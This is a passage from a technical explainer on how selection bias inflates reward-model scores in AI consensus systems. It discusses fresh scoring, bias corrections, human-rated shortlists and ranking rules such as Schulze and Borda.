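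Scoring the winner on fresh data does not correct a wrong choice. If errors led the system to pick a statement with a true score of 0.60 over one with 0.70, the fresh score will average 0.60, and the group still loses 0.10. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make the same distinction for experiments that pick the best of several treatments. They show that the winner's overestimate relative to its own true value equals its overestimate relative to the best option's true value plus the choice loss, which is the difference between the two true values. Fresh data on the winner alone can reveal only the overestimate relative to its own true value. To find out whether another statement was better, the organiser also needs fresh scores for the runners-up.

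### Two numbers for the minimum

Under the minimum rule, the lowest fresh estimate is, on average, below the true minimum. The fresh estimate for the person who had the lowest estimate in the first set is, on average, equal to or above it. The true minimum therefore lies between the two averages, as it does with the repeated ratings in the proposed experiment.

Both halves of this result have short proofs. Take the winning statement and its true approvals as fixed.

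1. As for any fixed statement, the lowest estimate can't exceed the estimate for the least satisfied member, so it averages no more than the true minimum.
2. The fresh estimate for the person whom the first set put lowest averages that person's true approval, because the fresh errors are independent of the errors that singled this person out. Nobody's true approval is below the true minimum, so this average can't be either.

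The second step mirrors a lemma in *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010). The paper's "double estimator" finds the option with the highest estimate in one set of data and reports that option's estimate from another set. Its average never exceeds the true maximum, and is lower whenever there is some chance that the option chosen from the first set isn't the best. Reversing the signs gives the result for the minimum.

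Van Hasselt used the double estimator to fix Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that overestimates the value of actions. In simulated roulette, almost every one-dollar bet lost 5.3 cents on average. With one of its two learning-rate settings, the standard algorithm still valued every bet at more than $20 after 100,000 rounds of learning. The double version did not significantly underestimate the bets' values.

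The table gives the average values for two kinds of statement, with σ = 0.1.

| True approvals | Lowest fresh estimate | True minimum | Fresh estimate for the person first put lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people at 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One at 0.60, four at 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

For an evenly approved statement, the last column is exactly right, because it doesn't matter which person is lowest in the first set. With a clear dissenter, both numbers are close to the true value. They are further apart when approvals vary within the group. The earlier figures for such groups put the true value between 0.44 and 0.52 for five people and between 0.28 and 0.44 for fifty.

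These are averages, so in a single case both numbers can be too high or both too low. An organiser who wants to avoid overstating agreement should report the lower one. The first set's estimate for the person it ranked lowest should not be used in place of a fresh one, because it tends to be too low. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out the same downward bias in estimates for low-ranked units in league tables of neighbourhoods and firms.

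### A second run of the same model

The proofs require independent errors, but two runs of the same reward model share offsets and other systematic errors, even if the prompt's wording changes.

Suppose the errors in two runs have a correlation of 0.75. In the example with one person and 16 drafts, the winner's second score averages 0.73 when the true value is 0.60, so three quarters of the inflation remains.

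Both ends of the bracket for the minimum can fall below the true value. If five people each have a true approval of 0.60 for a statement, the second run's estimate for the person the first run scored lowest averages 0.51, and the lowest estimate in the second run averages 0.48. An organiser who saw two numbers this close might conclude that the minimum was known almost exactly.

Training two reward models on ratings from different participants would make the models' errors more independent. But each model would be trained on only half the ratings, and if both were built on the same language model, they would still share its errors.

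### The price of splitting

Splitting a fixed amount of data between choosing and scoring leaves less for choosing. For two options with normal errors, Berman and colleagues give the average loss in true score from sometimes choosing the worse option as Δ × Φ(−Δ/s), where Δ is the difference between the true scores and s is the standard deviation of the estimated difference. If Δ and s are both 0.05, the loss is 0.008. Choosing with half the data multiplies s by √2 and raises the loss to 0.012.

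Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the loss from splitting the data in simulations modelled on JOBSTART, an American trial of job training at 13 sites. Choosing the best site with half the data and scoring it with the other half lowered the chosen site's true effect on earnings by $514 on average, or about 26 percent. In the same simulations, the ordinary estimate for the winning site was too high 85 to 90 percent of the time, and its 95 percent confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80 percent of the time.

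Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The analyst uses each half of the data to choose a winner, scores that winner on the other half, and averages the two scores. But the two winners may be different statements, in which case the average isn't an estimate of either one's score.

A consensus system can avoid the trade-off by choosing the winner with all its predictions and then collecting new ratings of it. This fits the results of Berman and colleagues, who compared nine methods in simulated experiments. They recommend choosing the winner using uncorrected estimates from all the data. For reporting the winner's value with little bias, cross-fitting did best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected estimate was good enough when one option was far ahead.

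They also warn that correcting for bias makes an estimate more variable. If a group already has an agreed statement, the corrected score of a new one might be too imprecise to justify the change.

### Correcting the score without new data

Andrews and colleagues developed a method that uses all the data both to choose the winner and to score it. The winner's estimate had to be higher than the runner-up's, so they treat it as a draw from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's estimate. They correct the estimate to the value that, if it were the winner's true score, would make the observed estimate the median of that cut-off distribution. The corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever option wins.

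The size of the correction depends on how close the runner-up was. Suppose the winner's score is 0.70 and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Runner-up's score | Winner's corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.69 | 0.02 |

Among 16 equally good drafts, the average gap between the two highest scores is about half a standard deviation, as in the middle row. The last row is implausible for a statement that probably has a moderate score. A narrow win is some evidence that the winner's true value is low, but it gives almost no information about how low.

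For this reason, Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid method by default. It first builds a wide interval that allows for every option at once, then applies the correction only within it. With 16 drafts, the estimate in the last row would stay above 0.34.

Their two applications show how much the size of the correction depends on how far the winner is ahead. In the JOBSTART trial, a site in San Jose raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years. When the US Department of Labor tried to copy the programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135. The corrections changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because that site was so far ahead of the others in the trial. The optimizer's curse therefore can't explain the failure to replicate, and the programme's success probably depended on local conditions.

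The second application selected neighbourhoods in the 50 largest American commuting zones by how well children from poorer families who grew up there do as adults. The ordinary estimates put the average advantage of the selected neighbourhoods at 12.25 percentile points of adult income. The hybrid method lowered this to 10.27, and the method without the wide interval lowered it to 8.19. The confidence intervals widened from 1.13 points to 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the other.

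These methods suit the mean rule, because they assume that each option's score is right on average before the choice. They can be adapted to the minimum, but only to estimate the approval of the person with the lowest prediction for the winning statement. That prediction must be above the best competing minimum, or the statement would have lost, and below the statement's second-lowest prediction. Suppose these limits are 0.50 and 0.58, with σ = 0.1. If the person's prediction is 0.54, the corrected estimate is also 0.54, but a prediction of 0.56 gives a corrected estimate of 0.86. Asking the person directly would take one question and be far more reliable.

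### Real ratings on a shortlist

Members' own ratings are the strongest form of fresh data, because they don't contain the reward model's errors. If members rate several drafts, the group can also correct a wrong choice. The system can use its predictions to cut 16 drafts down to a shortlist, then use the members' ratings to choose the winner.

The best shortlist length depends on the correlation between predicted and true scores. The group rates the drafts with the highest predicted scores and picks the best. The table shows what share of the possible improvement over a random draft this achieves on average. The figures are approximate and assume normally distributed scores and accurate ratings.

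| Drafts rated, out of 16 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 49% | 72% |
| 4 | 71% | 87% |
| 8 | 88% | 95% |

Four drafts give most of the benefit even when the predictions are poor. Adding four more helps much less, and members might rate a long list carelessly.

The predictions still determine the shortlist, so it is also biased against evenly approved statements. In the earlier example with eight evenly approved drafts and eight with a lone dissenter, a shortlist of the four drafts with the highest plug-in minimums would contain, on average, fewer than one evenly approved draft, even though all eight have a higher true minimum than the drafts with a dissenter. An organiser could reserve one or two places for drafts whose predicted approvals are close together.

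Under the minimum rule, the organiser can save effort by first asking the people predicted to approve least, because one low rating is enough to rule a draft out. For example, if all five members have rated the first draft and their lowest rating is 0.55, a second draft can't win once any member rates it at 0.40. If the member predicted to like it least gives that rating, the other four needn't rate it. If that member instead rates it above 0.55, the organiser asks the member with the next-lowest prediction. This method picks the same winner as having everyone rate every draft, but with fewer ratings.

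Everyone must still rate the winning draft. If only the person with the lowest predicted approval rated it, the reported minimum would be too high on average, as in the second half of the bracketing result.

The ratings also stop being fresh once the group has used them to choose. If four drafts are equally good and their rating scores have independent errors, the highest score under the mean rule is too high by about one standard deviation of that error. Having members rate only the winner again would remove this inflation, provided they don't repeat their first answers from memory.

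Tessler and colleagues suggest two lighter forms of human checking, which are showing members the model's predictions so they can correct them, and asking a member clarifying questions when its predictions for that member are uncertain. Experience with *Habermolt* suggests that the first is not enough alone. Its users can edit what their AI agents submit at any time, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. The lack of revisions from the other 83 is weak evidence that their agents were right, so an organiser who needs members' ratings should ask for them.

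### Combining predicted rankings

A system can also avoid some errors by discarding the scores and keeping only their order, as the Habermas Machine does. It combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which takes each pair of statements and counts how many members rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other statement wins. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strengths of the chains of majorities that link the statements.

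Ranking removes a person's constant offset completely, along with the effect of a model that stretches or compresses one person's scale.

Independent errors remain, but their effect shrinks as the group grows. Suppose everyone prefers statement A to B by 0.02 and σ = 0.1. The model predicts the right preference for 56 percent of members. The predicted majority is right 60 percent of the time for a group of five, 79 percent for 51 and 99 percent for 501.

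Errors shared by all members harm rankings as much as they harm scores. If the model also underrates A by 0.05 for everyone, the predicted majority favours A only 35 percent of the time with five people, 11 percent with 51 and almost never with 501.

Rankings also don't show how strongly someone objects. In the opening example, two people preferred statement A and Person 3 preferred B, so A wins, and it would still win if Person 3's approval of A fell to zero. A member who dislikes every draft can submit the same ranking as one who likes them all, so rankings can't show whether the winner is acceptable to everyone.

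A ranking also doesn't show how close two predictions were. Suppose the model predicts that one of three members ranks A first and B last among 16 drafts, while the other two rank B just above A. B wins the pairwise contest two to one. If the model has misjudged just one of those two narrow preferences, correcting it would make A the winner.

The Borda count is less sensitive to such errors. It gives a draft 15 points for each first place, 14 for each second and so on down to zero. A finishes ahead of B by 13 points, or by 15 if one narrow preference changes. But a gap in rank only roughly measures how strongly someone prefers A to B, because it also depends on how many drafts fall between them. Tessler and colleagues mention another approach that uses a range of possible preferences for each person, with a level of confidence for each, so that a narrow, uncertain preference would count for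 little.

Incomplete rankings add another error in *Habermolt*, where agents can add statements at any time. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update their rankings. A new statement that everyone would rank first therefore starts too low in every member's ranking.

The choice among ranking rules may matter less than these errors. *Habermolt* used the same rankings from ten deliberations to compare the Schulze method with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each statement's strength from its pairwise wins. Two language models judged whether each rule's winner represented the participants better than a statement written in a single step. One judge preferred the Schulze winner in 62 percent of decisive comparisons and the Bradley–Terry winner in 57 percent. The other preferred them in 93 and 88 percent. Both judges were predicting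 what participants would think, so the comparison may contain the same kinds of error as the rankings.

An organiser can use predicted rankings to draw up the shortlist and then ask members to rate the shortlisted statements, not just rank them. The model's offsets would not affect the shortlist, and the ratings would show how strongly anyone objects.
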